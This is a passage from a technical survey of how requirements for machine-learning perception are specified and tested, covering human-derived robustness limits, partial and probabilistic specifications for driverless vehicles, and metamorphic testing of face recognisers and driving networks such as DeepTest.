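| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |

For frost, a car recogniser must therefore not lose accuracy for visual changes up to 0.84, and must keep its labels as reliably for changes up to 0.91 as for the mildest changes. Most of these ranges go far beyond the tiny changes that local robustness usually covers.

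The limits apply only to the kind of picture that people saw. With CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, both frost limits were 0.61, and the contrast limit for keeping the same answer was 0.86 instead of 0.28. The limits also depend on the number of participants. With fewer participants, a drop in performance has to be larger to be statistically significant, so a smaller study would tend to set higher limits and make the requirement stricter for the machine.

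#### Why no model passed

Hu and colleagues checked 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. Their check of ResNet50 with random noise helps explain this. The model was right on 99.53 per cent of the originals and 99.08 per cent of the noisy pictures, a drop of 0.0045 with a standard error of 0.0061. To pass, the upper limit of the drop had to be zero or less:

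0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145 > 0

The researchers conclude that ResNet50 does not satisfy the requirement, but strictly they have only failed to show that it does. The drop is smaller than its standard error, so there may be no real drop. Prediction-preservation gave the same outcome, with 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 ≈ 0.0085.

With a standard error of that size, even a perfect model would have failed. A score of 100 per cent on the noisy pictures would have been an improvement of 0.0047, and −0.0047 + 0.0100 is still above zero. More test pictures would reduce the standard error, but a model equally good on noisy and clean pictures would still usually fail. The usual remedy is to allow a small loss. With an allowance of 1.5 percentage points, ResNet50 would have passed on the same data, although somebody would have to justify that figure.

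Comparing the models is more informative than the verdicts. On JPEG compression, one of the seven CIFAR-10 models ranked second in both accuracy on a standard benchmark and correctness-preservation, but last in prediction-preservation, so its overall accuracy did not show how often its answers changed.

### What a glance at a car says about driving

A participant who correctly chose "car" did not have to say where the car was, how far away it was or whether it was moving. People could still recognise cars at a blur of 0.98, near the top of the scale, but they could hardly have judged a following distance from such a picture. A model could therefore meet the requirement and still be no use for keeping a safe following distance.

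Choosing between two answers is also easier than detection. Half the photographs contained cars, so a participant who saw nothing would be right about half the time. A perception component has to find an unknown number of objects in a wide scene, and may report objects that are not there.

In other respects, the experiment sets too low a standard for the machine. Hu and colleagues limited the exposure to 200 milliseconds to make the comparison with a network fair, but a driver can look for longer and watch an object move. People given more time might tolerate larger changes, which would make the requirement stricter. Human vision is also the wrong limit for radar, which can detect a vehicle in fog that no driver could see through.

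The experiment does justify a minimum requirement for one narrow ability. If people can tell at a glance that a frosted photograph contains a car, a component that cannot do so has a weakness worth investigating. Hu and colleagues say their definitions also apply to object detection, but they tested only classification. In an experiment closer to driving, people could mark each vehicle and estimate its distance in images from the driverless vehicle's cameras.

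### Properties that any correct answer must have

Engineers can also specify part of the task by writing down facts that must be true of any correct output. *ISO 26262*, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that engineers specify each component fully and then verify it against that specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argues that a concept such as "pedestrian" needs examples as well as rules, but that engineers can still require a *partial specification*, for example that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet (2.7 metres) tall.

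This rule is a partial oracle. It can catch a lamp post labelled as a pedestrian, but not a pedestrian the detector has missed. The paper suggests using the rule to filter out false detections, but if the component overestimates the distance to a real person, it will also overestimate their height, and the filter might discard the detection.

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Czarnecki turned the idea into a proposed change to the standard. Developers would have to write the strongest partial specification they could and set requirements for the training and test data. The rules can exclude impossible answers, while the data can supply examples of what the rules do not define. But it is hard to audit whether a specification is the strongest possible, because a reviewer can show that it is too weak only by thinking of a better rule.

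Partial specifications can also cover several frames. One example in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) requires the box around each detected car to overlap with itself for at least three frames and by at least 10 per cent of its area. A program can check this without knowing where the cars really are. The check can flag a box that jumps across the road, but not a car that the detector never finds.

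#### Requirements in a glossary of visible features

In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) write partial specifications as "if … then" sentences, using a fixed glossary of things visible in an image. One driving requirement is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the network shall not accelerate. They tested it on a single network that turns a camera image directly into steering and acceleration. The requirement links the scene to the car's response, so a program can check it without a list of objects.

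A tester also needs images that match the "if" part. The method produces them in three steps:

1. Programs label the training images with glossary terms. For simulated roads, they derive the terms from a map of which vehicle is in which lane. For photographs, they put yes-or-no questions to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text.
2. The researchers select the images that meet the condition and use them to adapt an image generator.
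3. The generator makes 1,000 new images, and a program checks the network's output for each against the "then" part.

The researchers tried to make the driving requirements weaker than Virginia law, so that every failure would also be a violation. They chose a distance of 10 metres because they considered it shorter than the two-second gap in the state's driving manual, and they required only that the car not accelerate, not that it brake. However, a car moving at less than 5 m/s (18 km/h) covers less than 10 metres in two seconds, so one that moves off gently in a queue could fail the test without driving too close.

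Mozumder and colleagues wrote 23 requirements for four collections of images. They evaluated 19 of these most closely, covering handwritten digits, faces and simulated driving. Classifiers trained for the purpose judged that 91.9 per cent of the images generated for those 19 met the stated condition, or 82.3 per cent for driving alone. The tests produced failures for 17 of the 19 requirements.

The researchers reported a false positive rate below 11.5 per cent for every requirement they checked by hand, but this is a share of all tests, not of the reported failures. One requirement said that the car should accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres ahead. People inspected 30 failures and found a vehicle within 10 metres in every one, so the network had not broken the requirement. The false positive rate was only 11.3 per cent because most of the 1,000 tests passed. The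 researchers then removed training images with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead and adapted the generator again. Only one of 1,000 new tests failed, and that image did not meet the condition either.

Another failure exposed a problem with the requirement, which said that the car should slow down if a red or yellow light controlled its lane. The network very often violated it, but in the pictures the red light was a long way down the road. Mozumder and colleagues suggest that a developer might add "within 25 metres" to the requirement. At 40 km/h, a car braking at a comfortable 2 m/s² needs about 31 metres to stop, so the amended requirement would accept a car that started braking too late to stop comfortably.

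The face requirements concern whether the classifier detects glasses. For example, it should report glasses if a person is wearing them and has wavy hair. This requirement covers a far wider variety of faces than a small pixel distance could. A comparison of passing and failing images suggested that the person's gender might affect the result. The method does not extend easily to recognising a person, because a newly generated face belongs to nobody and the tester therefore has no correct name to check against.

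*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) replaces the glossary with reference pictures. A network converts each picture into a vector, much as a face recogniser does, and the requirement limits the distance between the current view and the reference. In one robot example, the condition "object not grasped" holds while the distance is at most 0.409. As the gripper closes, the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the condition fails at the fourth. Engineers no longer have to describe a grasp in words, but they have to choose the pictures and calibrate the threshold, and the result depends on which images the network maps to nearby vectors.

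### Adding conditions and probabilities

A requirement to detect pedestrians is incomplete unless it specifies how reliably and under what conditions. AMLAS, guidance from researchers at the University of York, sets out six stages for building a *safety case* for a learned component. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the component is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the second stage, developers write performance requirements for what the component must do and robustness requirements for the conditions in which it must do it. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) warn in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not suit learned components.

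In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) propose joining the two kinds. In their example, when the vehicle is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing "in their correct position" under every condition in a numbered list. A tester would also need to know how far off a position can be and still count as correct. Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi (2020) used a tolerance of 50 centimetres in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*.

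The listed conditions are ways a camera can deteriorate, such as a scratched lens, a loose mounting or an unstable power supply. Shahbeigi and colleagues give each of 22 factors two or three possible states and combine the states within five groups. This produces 252 combinations, each a separate requirement. They do not combine states across groups, which would produce more than 80 million combinations, so the requirements omit cases such as a scratched lens in poor light.

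Some of the states also make the requirement contradictory. The proposal defines a "high" level of lens scratches as one that impairs object detection, then includes that level among the conditions in which detection must work. Defining the level by the length or area of the scratches would avoid this. No experiment has yet tested the proposal.

#### Probabilities in structured English

NASA's open-source tool FRET translates requirements from a restricted form of English into temporal logic. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, extended it to probabilities. One requirement comes from an aircraft system that combines cameras and other sensors. If something enters the runway during automatic take-off, the system must detect it at the next time step with a probability above 0.99. Slightly simplified,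 the formula is:

G( takeoff_mode ∧ incursion ⟹ P>0.99( X detected ) )

X means "at the next time step". P is placed so that the 0.99 applies to what happens after an incursion. If P applied to the whole sentence, a system that never detected anything could still pass as long as incursions were rare.

The extended tool could express 334 of 391 requirements from published work and industry, including all 21 from the aircraft system. Most of the other 57 needed features that FRET already lacked, such as time windows that do not start at zero.

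A formal requirement can be exact and still differ from its English version. Another aircraft requirement asks for detection before the distance becomes unsafe, "with probability greater than 0.99%", but the formal version uses 0.9999. Read literally, a detector that missed 99 of every 100 incursions would meet the English requirement. The formal version is also satisfied if the detector never notices the incursion, as long as the aircraft never gets too close. The English version does not clearly allow this.

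To test such a requirement directly, a tester would need about 30,000 independent incursions without a miss to support a probability of 0.9999 with 95 per cent confidence, by the 3/n rule. The company behind the aircraft system instead checked the requirements against a probabilistic model of the system, so the result depends on whether the model's error rates are right.

### Which misses cause a crash

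None of these methods gives a reason to require that a detector find 99 per cent of objects rather than 95. Engineers can sometimes derive the figure from the requirements for the whole vehicle. *Safe AI* (2022) describes this as computing a *weakest precondition*, the least demanding condition on the perception component's output that still guarantees safe behaviour by the controller. Suppose a car needs a gap of 43.2 metres, as in the earlier example, and its controller responds when the reported gap falls to 50 metres. Under this rule, the component may overstate the gap by up to 6.8 metres and understate it by any amount, a difference that an average error treating both directions alike would not capture.

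*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) applies similar reasoning to failure rates. For motorway driving, it finds that severe perception misses must be rarer than 1 in 10,000 for the vehicle to have severe accidents about as often as human drivers do. The calculation assumes that misses are equally likely at every speed, which may not hold because a faster vehicle needs to detect objects from further away.

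*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) works through the case of a vehicle approaching a stopped car at 40 km/h. A lidar-based detector checks for the car ten times a second. A single miss does no harm, because a tracking program keeps the car on record until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. After the ninth miss, the vehicle stops braking and may accelerate.

The researchers calculated how long the vehicle can accelerate before it can no longer avoid a crash. In the worst case, it stops braking 19.65 metres from the car, having slowed to about 7.9 m/s. If it then accelerates at 3.02 m/s² for 0.48 seconds, it reaches 9.4 m/s with 15.5 metres left, and an emergency stop takes 15.4 metres. If it accelerates for any longer, it will hit the car. At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds corresponds to five more misses, so a crash requires at least 14 in total. *Explaining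 Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same figures for a detector that works on two-dimensional images, and counts a miss as hazardous only within a marked region of the image.

The resulting requirement excludes most of what an accuracy score measures. For this hazard, Salay and colleagues count only misses of the vehicle directly ahead, so failing to detect a parked car or a distant cyclist does not count against the detector. Other hazards would need their own counts.

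The pattern of misses also matters. In uncrowded scenes, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 per cent of frames. If those misses occur independently, the chance of 14 or more during an approach of 55 frames is about 1 in 1.7 million. If the detector instead always misses an unusual 5.2 per cent of cars and always finds the rest, its average accuracy is the same, but it fails on about 1 approach in 19. Salay and colleagues assume independence, but acknowledge that it is unlikely to hold for unusual cars.

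They allowed for sampling error by using the upper end of a 99 per cent confidence interval for each miss rate.

| | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit of the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Limit on the chance of 14 or more misses | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 490 |

The overall limit, weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, is about 1 crash in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car every 500 metres, so this limit would permit a crash every 5,000 kilometres. The true crash rate could be much lower, since they also assume that any 14 misses cause a crash, even when the misses are spread out.

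Crowded scenes are rare and had a slightly lower measured miss rate, but they account for nearly 90 per cent of that limit because the researchers had only 67 crowded frames. With 1,479 such frames and the same miss rate, the limit would have been about nine times lower.

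## Testing face recognition with metamorphic relations

A tester needs reliably labelled photographs to measure a face recogniser's error rates. With unlabelled photographs, the tester can still check whether the software's answers are consistent with each other. If the software gives one name for a photograph and a different name for the same photograph with glasses drawn on, at least one answer is wrong, whoever the person is. The rule that the two names should match is a *metamorphic relation*, and checking software against such rules is called metamorphic testing. The computer scientist T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed the method in 1998.

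### What a violation proves

A common example is the sine function, for which sin(x) = sin(π − x). A tester who does not know the sine of 1 can run the program on 1 and then on π − 1. The first input is the *seed test case*, and the second, which the tester derives from the first, is the *follow-up test case*. If the program returns 0.84 for one and 0.81 for the other, at least one answer is wrong.

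Zhu and colleagues give a general form for a program P:

V(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ R(x₁, …, xₙ, P(x₁), …, P(xₙ))

V is the *applicability condition*, which picks out the inputs that the relation covers. R is the *correctness condition*, which the outputs must satisfy. For the sine function, V is x₁ + x₂ = π and R is P(x₁) = P(x₂). The relation is valid if correct outputs always satisfy R when the inputs satisfy V. For two such inputs, this means

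P(x₁) correct ∧ P(x₂) correct ⟹ R

and therefore, writing ∨ for "or",

¬R ⟹ P(x₁) wrong ∨ P(x₂) wrong.

A metamorphic relation is a partial oracle. A violation shows that at least one output is wrong, but not which one, and agreement does not show that either is right. A program that returned 0 for every number would satisfy the sine relation, and so would one that returned x(π − x).

The argument also fails if the relation is invalid. In *Morphy*, Zhu, Bayley and colleagues (2019) checked the sine, cosine and tangent functions of Java's mathematical library against a list of identities and reported an error rate of 0.957 per cent. All the errors involved the tangent. Some arose where the tangent is undefined, such as at 3π/2, and others because rounding differences exceeded the permitted 10⁻¹². The errors are more likely to come from the relations than from the library. Adding an applicability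 condition to exclude the undefined points and choosing a more suitable tolerance would probably have removed them.

For face recognition, Zhu and colleagues write the glasses relation as

FaceOf(x) = FaceOf(AddGlasses(x)).

If the photograph shows Maria Rossi, who is in the database, the possible results include these:

| Answer for the original | Answer with glasses | Relation | Wrong answers |
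|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Maria | Holds | None |
| Maria | Anna | Violated | The second |
| Anna | Maria | Violated | The first |
| Anna | Anna | Holds | Both |
| No match | No match | Holds | Both |

A tester without labels can see only whether the two answers agree. Three of the rows look like passes, but in two of them both answers are wrong.

*Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to image search. If an alteration preserves a picture's meaning, the search results should stay in the same category, and a change of category counts as a fault. The main difficulty is establishing that the alteration preserves the meaning.

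### Seeds, transformations and relations

To use a relation, a tester needs inputs that satisfy its applicability condition. For the glasses relation, that could mean searching for two photographs of one person that are alike except for the glasses. Datamorphic testing, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, avoids the search by making the second input from the first. It describes a test as a triple ⟨S, D, M⟩:

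- S is a finite set of seeds, such as portraits.
- D is a set of *datamorphisms*, which are transformations that turn existing inputs into new ones. Each has its own applicability condition and may have parameters, such as the style of glasses.
- M is a set of *metamorphisms*, which are metamorphic relations that refer to those transformations.

A program can then apply every transformation to every seed, run the software on the results and check the relations. The seeds need labels only if a transformation uses them. This can save a lot of money. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) gives the cost of labelling images by hand as a reason to use metamorphic testing on software that estimates the position of a person's body.

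Morphy is a Java tool for running such tests. The tester writes each transformation and relation as a short piece of code, and the tool records which seed and transformation produced each test case and which relations it passed. One case study tests a program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. From four seed triangles, 20 transformations produced 80 more. For example, one transformation swaps two of the sides, and the matching relation requires the answer to stay the same. The 84 test cases met every requirement on a well-known checklist for this problem. A transformation can also combine two inputs. If a classifier gives different answers for two numbers, the tester can narrow down where the boundary lies by repeatedly taking the midpoint of two inputs with different answers. *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory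 Datamorphic Testing* (2021) develops this technique further.

We can't be as sure that an edit to a photograph preserves the person's identity as we are that swapping two sides of a triangle never changes its type.

### Four products and 2,600 edited faces

Zhu and colleagues tried their method on four face recognition products. Three were online services from Tencent, Baidu and Face++, and the fourth was SeetaFace, an open-source program that they ran on their own computer. As seeds, they chose 200 photographs of different people at random from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits. A neural network called AttGAN made 13 edits to each, such as adding glasses, changing the hair colour or making the person look younger, which produced 2,600 new images. Each product compared every edited image with its original and returned a similarity score from 0 to 100. For each transformation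 T, the relation was

FaceSimile(x, T(x)) ≥ 80.

The researchers also tested the products on a similar number of real photographs of about 200 public figures, with several pictures of each person in varied poses and lighting.

| Average similarity score | Tencent | Baidu | Face++ | SeetaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown hair | 99.96 | 97.30 | 95.31 | 90.20 |
| Glasses | 99.07 | 93.71 | 91.23 | 73.82 |
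| Bushy eyebrows | 99.66 | 91.85 | 92.49 | 67.93 |
| "Young" | 99.96 | 95.38 | 93.09 | 79.24 |
| All 13 edits | 99.70 | 94.75 | 93.03 | 80.32 |
| Real photographs | 96.38 | 84.50 | 86.81 | 63.57 |

Products that scored higher on the edited images tended to score higher on the real ones, with a correlation of 0.99. Zhu and colleagues concluded that tests with edited images give valid results and can distinguish between products by how well they recognise people.

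A correlation based on four products is weak evidence for this. The usual approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.5 to almost 1. Much of the correlation comes from SeetaFace, which scored far below the others on both sets. Baidu and Face++, the two closest products, swapped ranks between the edited and the real images.

A more basic problem with comparing the averages is that each product has its own scale, so the correlation may mostly show that some products give higher numbers than others. A product that returned 99 for every pair of pictures would do very well on both sets, even though it could not tell people apart. For the same reason, a threshold of 80 may not be equally strict for all four products. SeetaFace averaged only 64 on real photographs of the same person, so a sensible threshold for it may well be lower.

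Scores are safer to compare within one product because the scale stays the same. SeetaFace scored 22 points lower for bushy eyebrows than for brown hair, and Baidu's average was also lowest for bushy eyebrows. Both products may rely heavily on eyebrows, or AttGAN may have changed more of the face than it was supposed to.

Averages also hide individual violations. Tencent's scores averaged 99.2 for the edit that makes people bald, but one person's edited picture scored only 74, below the minimum of 80 that the relation requires for every image. The analysis reports averages and standard deviations instead of the number of violations.

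It also leaves out images for which a product returned no score, because it found no face or because the connection to an online service timed out. SeetaFace returned no score for 143 edited images but only eight real photographs, and it ran locally, so timeouts cannot explain the difference. Tencent returned no score for 85 edited images and 17 real photographs. Some of the originals may have been difficult too, since Tencent returned no score for any of one person's 13 edits. But if products often cannot find a face in the edited images, those images may differ from real photographs in ways that the averages do not show.

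A product can look much better than it is if its accuracy is averaged only over the images in which it finds a face. In *OODFace*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a Tencent service that was 99.8 per cent accurate on a standard set of unaltered photographs. When they added random noise light enough that people could still recognise the faces, the service found no face in 48.9 per cent of the images.

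### Whether an edited picture shows the same person

The glasses relation is valid only if the edited picture still shows the same person. Zhu and colleagues checked this using the products' similarity scores, which averaged between 80 and 99.7. From these scores, they concluded that the edited images were very close to the originals and therefore valid as test cases.

This argument is circular because the scores come from the products under test, so it assumes that those products score faces correctly. If SeetaFace gives a low score to a picture with bushy eyebrows, it may have failed to recognise the person, or it may have correctly detected that the face has changed. A tester who accepts only high-scoring images as valid will throw away the images that could reveal a fault.

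Even a small share of bad edits can account for most of the violations. Suppose AttGAN turns 2 per cent of the 2,600 images into somebody else, and the recogniser correctly rejects all 52. If the recogniser also wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the remaining images, that adds about 25 violations. Bad edits would then cause about two thirds of the 77 violations. A person could look through the 77 pictures in a few minutes and remove the bad ones. But this check would miss cases where AttGAN produces a different person and the recogniser wrongly accepts the match.

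Few people would say that brown hair turns somebody into another person, but this is more doubtful for one of the 13 edits, which changes a woman's picture into a man's. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes making such images with a newer editor and having people filter out the bad ones. The annotators looked at nine features, including the jawline, chin, brow ridge and cheekbones. These features also help to distinguish one person from another, so the more convincingly an edit changes someone's sex, the weaker the case that it still shows the same person. All four products gave the woman-to-man edit a lower average than their overall average, which may be the right response.

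Making someone look younger is less doubtful in principle, because everyone has been younger and a recogniser may have to match old photographs. But the editor has to estimate what the person looked like when younger. To preserve identity over a wider range of ages, *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space* (2025) had to restrict which features the editor could change.

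A tester can use records to establish who was in an ordinary photograph, but not whom an edited face shows, because no camera recorded that face. For large edits, the tester has to decide what counts as the same person before the metamorphic relation can be valid or invalid.

### A relation for different people

Every relation so far requires the answer to stay the same after an edit. A program that outputs "same person" for every pair of pictures satisfies them all. It could score 100 on the 2,600 edited images, which is higher than Tencent's score.

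The tester therefore needs a second kind of relation, which requires different people to stay different:

different(x, y) ⟹ FaceSimile(x, y) < t ∧ FaceSimile(x, T(y)) < t

Here x and y are photographs of different people, and t is the product's threshold for a match. The tester needs to know that the people are different, but not who they are. If the labels and edits are valid, a violation of this relation is a false match, and rejecting an edited picture of the same person is a false non-match. Moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other, so a product cannot satisfy both relations through that change alone.

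The Morphy paper reuses the edited faces for an experiment of this kind. Its code picks two original photographs at random, then replaces one with each of its 13 edited versions. Zhu and colleagues describe the test as checking whether a product can tell different people apart in the edited images if it can do so in the originals. Taken literally, this description again lets the program that always outputs "same person" pass, because that program never meets the condition of telling the originals apart. The formula above avoids this by also requiring a "different" result for the original pair.

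The code also chooses the two photographs independently, so it can choose the same file twice. With 200 photographs, this would happen in about one pair in 200, and a correct product would report a match. The paper shows the results for one product in a screenshot of average scores. Its summary of the case studies lists 25 coded relations for the triangle program, 30 for the trigonometric functions and none for face recognition, so the tool had no face relation to check automatically.

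A program that ignored faces and compared backgrounds would probably pass both kinds of relation, because an edited portrait usually keeps its background and two random portraits rarely share one. Changing only the background, as suggested earlier, gives a third relation that would catch this program.

| Faulty program | Editing the face keeps the match | Different people stay different | Changing the background keeps the match |
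|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "same person" | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Always says "different people" | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Compares only backgrounds | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Database searches can be tested with further relations. For example, if a search finds Maria, removing Anna from the database should not stop it from finding Maria. A system that calculates each score from two pictures alone and returns the best match satisfies this relation automatically, so its developers would learn little from the test. The test is more useful for the systems NIST describes, which adjust each score according to the other faces in the database.

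### What newer image editors change

AttGAN offers a fixed list of edits. Newer editors accept instructions in ordinary language, so a tester can ask for a particular hat or moustache. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six of these editors, including Google's Nano Banana, on 1,066 celebrity portraits. The study used 169 attributes, gave the editors four instructions in a row for each portrait and evaluated about a million images.

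After each edit, a face recogniser compared the result with other photographs of the same celebrity. For most editors, the similarity score was on average 22 to 32 per cent lower than for the original portrait. For one editor, Flux-Dev, it was more than 80 per cent lower. On CelebA portraits, the other editors lowered the score by 19 to 28 per cent when they changed the hair and by 32 to 53 per cent when they changed the pose. Changing the pose is therefore a riskier transformation than changing the hair, even though a real person's identity stays the same when they turn their head.

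Nair and colleagues say most editors preserve over 70 per cent of a person's identity, but a similarity score does not measure a share of identity. A score of 0.95 that falls by 30 per cent becomes about 0.67. The recogniser and its threshold determine whether that is still a match.

The editors also made about 25 unrequested changes for every 100 instructions. Several changed the hair to brown when the instruction was to give the person a bob cut. If a recogniser then fails, the tester cannot tell which change caused the failure. The count is approximate because the AI model that catalogued each face agreed with human annotators about 80 per cent of the time.

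These extra changes were more common in pictures of men, especially dark-skinned men, and in most cases they were also more common in pictures of older people. When edited images are used to compare a recogniser's performance across groups, the recogniser might appear to work less well for older people only because the editor altered their faces more.

Better editing does not remove the circularity. Nair and colleagues measured identity with a face recogniser, as did *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (2026), which examined edits to facial expressions. In that paper, the distance between the original and edited faces grew as the editors changed more facial movements at once, and one editor, MagicFace, exceeded the threshold for a match. According to *SCOUT* (2026), developers of face editors also often use existing recognisers, such as ArcFace, to make their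 editors preserve identity. If a tester uses an editor developed with ArcFace to test ArcFace, the editor's developers have already selected for the result that the relation requires.

#### Asking people instead

People can provide a check that does not depend on a recogniser. In *AlignFace*, Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026) showed 78 people an original face and two edited versions and asked which version looked more like the original. They collected judgements on 480 sets and trained a new similarity measure on most of them. The measure agreed with people about 87 per cent of the time. Three well-known recognisers, FaceNet, CosFace and ArcFace, agreed with people significantly less often.

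The comparison favours the new measure because the researchers trained it for this task and left out sets on which people were closely divided. It still suggests that a recogniser's score is a poor substitute for asking people whether an edit has changed a face. However, the participants judged resemblance, and different people can look alike.

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, tested identity matching directly. They generated 600 artificial people and varied each one's pose, lighting, age and expression. They then made 12,000 pairs that should show the same person and 36,000 that should show different people of the same race and sex, so the test covered both kinds of relation. Nine annotators rated each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different", and the researchers used the consensus as the ground truth.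 The three recognisers they tested were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on white ones.

This removes the circularity, because the systems under test no longer decide whether the images are valid. But it took 432,000 human judgements of pairs, which brings back much of the human work that metamorphic testing is meant to avoid. People can also misjudge faces, and Liang and colleagues note that modern recognisers can outperform expert face analysts, so a recogniser that disagrees with the annotators about a difficult pair is not necessarily wrong.

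#### What the edited images add

*OODFace* provides broader evidence than the original experiment on whether recognisers rank the same on edited images as on ordinary photographs. Kang and colleagues started with labelled pairs of photographs, including a standard set of 6,000. They applied ten changes of appearance, such as age, expression, pose and make-up, and 20 kinds of picture damage, such as blur and noise, each at five levels of severity. They then measured the accuracy of 19 open-source recognisers and three commercial services. Accuracy on labelled pairs is a better measure than an average similarity score because it does not depend on how each product scales its scores.

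Recognisers that were more accurate on the original photographs also tended to be less affected by changes of appearance. This supports the idea that edited faces can be used to rank recognisers sensibly, but the ranking may add little to an ordinary accuracy test. Resistance to picture damage was unrelated to accuracy on the originals. A tester who already has labelled photographs may therefore learn more by adding noise or blur than by adding glasses, and noise or blur is also less likely to make the person look like someone else.

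## Metamorphic relations for driverless vehicles

A face recogniser should give the same name whether or not it is raining in the picture, but a driverless vehicle should slow down in rain. Even an output that rain should not affect, such as the steering angle on a straight road, can vary slightly without being wrong. Testing with a metamorphic relation that requires identical outputs, like the glasses relation, would therefore find faults in a vehicle that drives well. Relations for driving usually allow a small difference or specify the direction in which the output should change.

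### Tolerance, direction and irrelevance

Let x be a camera image, T(x) an altered version of it, and θ and v the steering angle and speed that the system chooses. A *tolerance* relation limits how much an output may change:

|θ(x) − θ(T(x))| ≤ δ

If δ is 2 degrees, a car that steers 5 degrees to the left in the original image may steer between 3 and 7 degrees to the left after a tester adds rain.

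A *directional* relation says which way the output should move, and sometimes how far. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*, describe a program that turns written rules into tests. In one of their rules, the car should slow down by at least 30 per cent if a pedestrian appears at the roadside:

(v(x) − v(T(x))) / v(x) ≥ 0.3

A car that chose 50 km/h for the empty roadside has to choose 35 km/h or less once the pedestrian is there.

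An *irrelevance* relation says that something should make no difference. For example, objects off the road must not hide objects on it. If O is the set of obstacles that the perception component finds on the road, and O′ is the set it finds after a tester adds something elsewhere, then

O ⊆ O′

This means that every obstacle in O must also be in O′.

A relation in any of these forms can still be wrong. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) requires a car to slow down at night, in rain, and when a vehicle or pedestrian appears in front of it. These relations are reasonable for a moving car, but a stationary car cannot slow down. The paper also requires a car avoiding an obstacle to keep its steering unchanged if its speed changes. This relation is more doubtful, because a driver approaching an obstacle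 faster may need to steer earlier and more gently.

### DeepTest's tolerance

Tian, Jana and colleagues introduced DeepTest, an early tool for testing driving networks in this way, in 2017 and presented it at a conference in 2018. They tested three neural networks that had come second, third and sixth in a competition run by the online school Udacity. Each network turned camera images into a steering angle and did not control speed. The researchers changed the images' brightness and contrast, blurred, shifted, rotated and stretched them, and added artificial fog and rain. They also searched for combinations of changes that activated more of each network's neurons.

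Tian and colleagues rejected strict equality because an image usually has no single correct steering angle. They used this tolerance instead:

(θ̂ − θ_T)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here θ̂ is the human label for the original image, θ_T is the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses λ. Unlike most metamorphic relations, this one compares an output with a human label, so it works only with labelled images.

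The formula can allow large errors. The researchers scaled the angles so that 1 stood for 25 degrees, and a network called Chauffeur had an MSE of 0.06. With λ = 5, its angle could differ from the label by √0.3 ≈ 0.55, or about 14 degrees, before the tool reported an error. The tolerance is wider for less accurate networks, so Epoch, with an MSE of 0.10, could be off by about 18 degrees.

The number of reported errors depends heavily on λ:

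| λ | Single simple changes | Rain | Fog | Combined changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 | 1,148 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 1,483 | 5,452 | 930 |
| 5 | 330 | 741 | 4,448 | 820 |
| 10 | 3 | 63 | 2,801 | 597 |

Tian and colleagues chose λ = 5, which gave 6,339 errors. One network's results in fog account for 4,112 of them, so a single weakness may explain most of the total. The researchers checked the reported errors and judged 130, or 2 per cent, to be false alarms, in which the network's answer was safe. The share was 8 per cent for the simple changes. They describe this check as subjective and approximate.

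Some changes to an image also change how the car should steer. After a rotation of 30 degrees, for example, someone would have to look at the image to work out the correct steering. To exclude such cases, the researchers dropped any simple change that altered the network's average error by more than a set amount. However, this is circular, like using a face recogniser's own scores to decide which edited faces are valid. If a network failed on every brightened image, the filter would drop brightening as an invalid change, and those errors would go unreported.

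At least some of the violations reflected a weakness that developers could reduce. When the researchers retrained Epoch with some of the foggy and rainy images, its mean squared error on the rest fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain.

### Stray points and missing obstacles

In a study published in 2019, Zhou and Sun tested Baidu's driving system, Apollo, which was already controlling vehicles on the road. Baidu is a Chinese technology company. Apollo's lidar software uses a detailed map to identify a "region of interest", made up of roads and junctions, and discards all lidar points outside it. A neural network then finds obstacles among the remaining points, and another program draws a box around each one.

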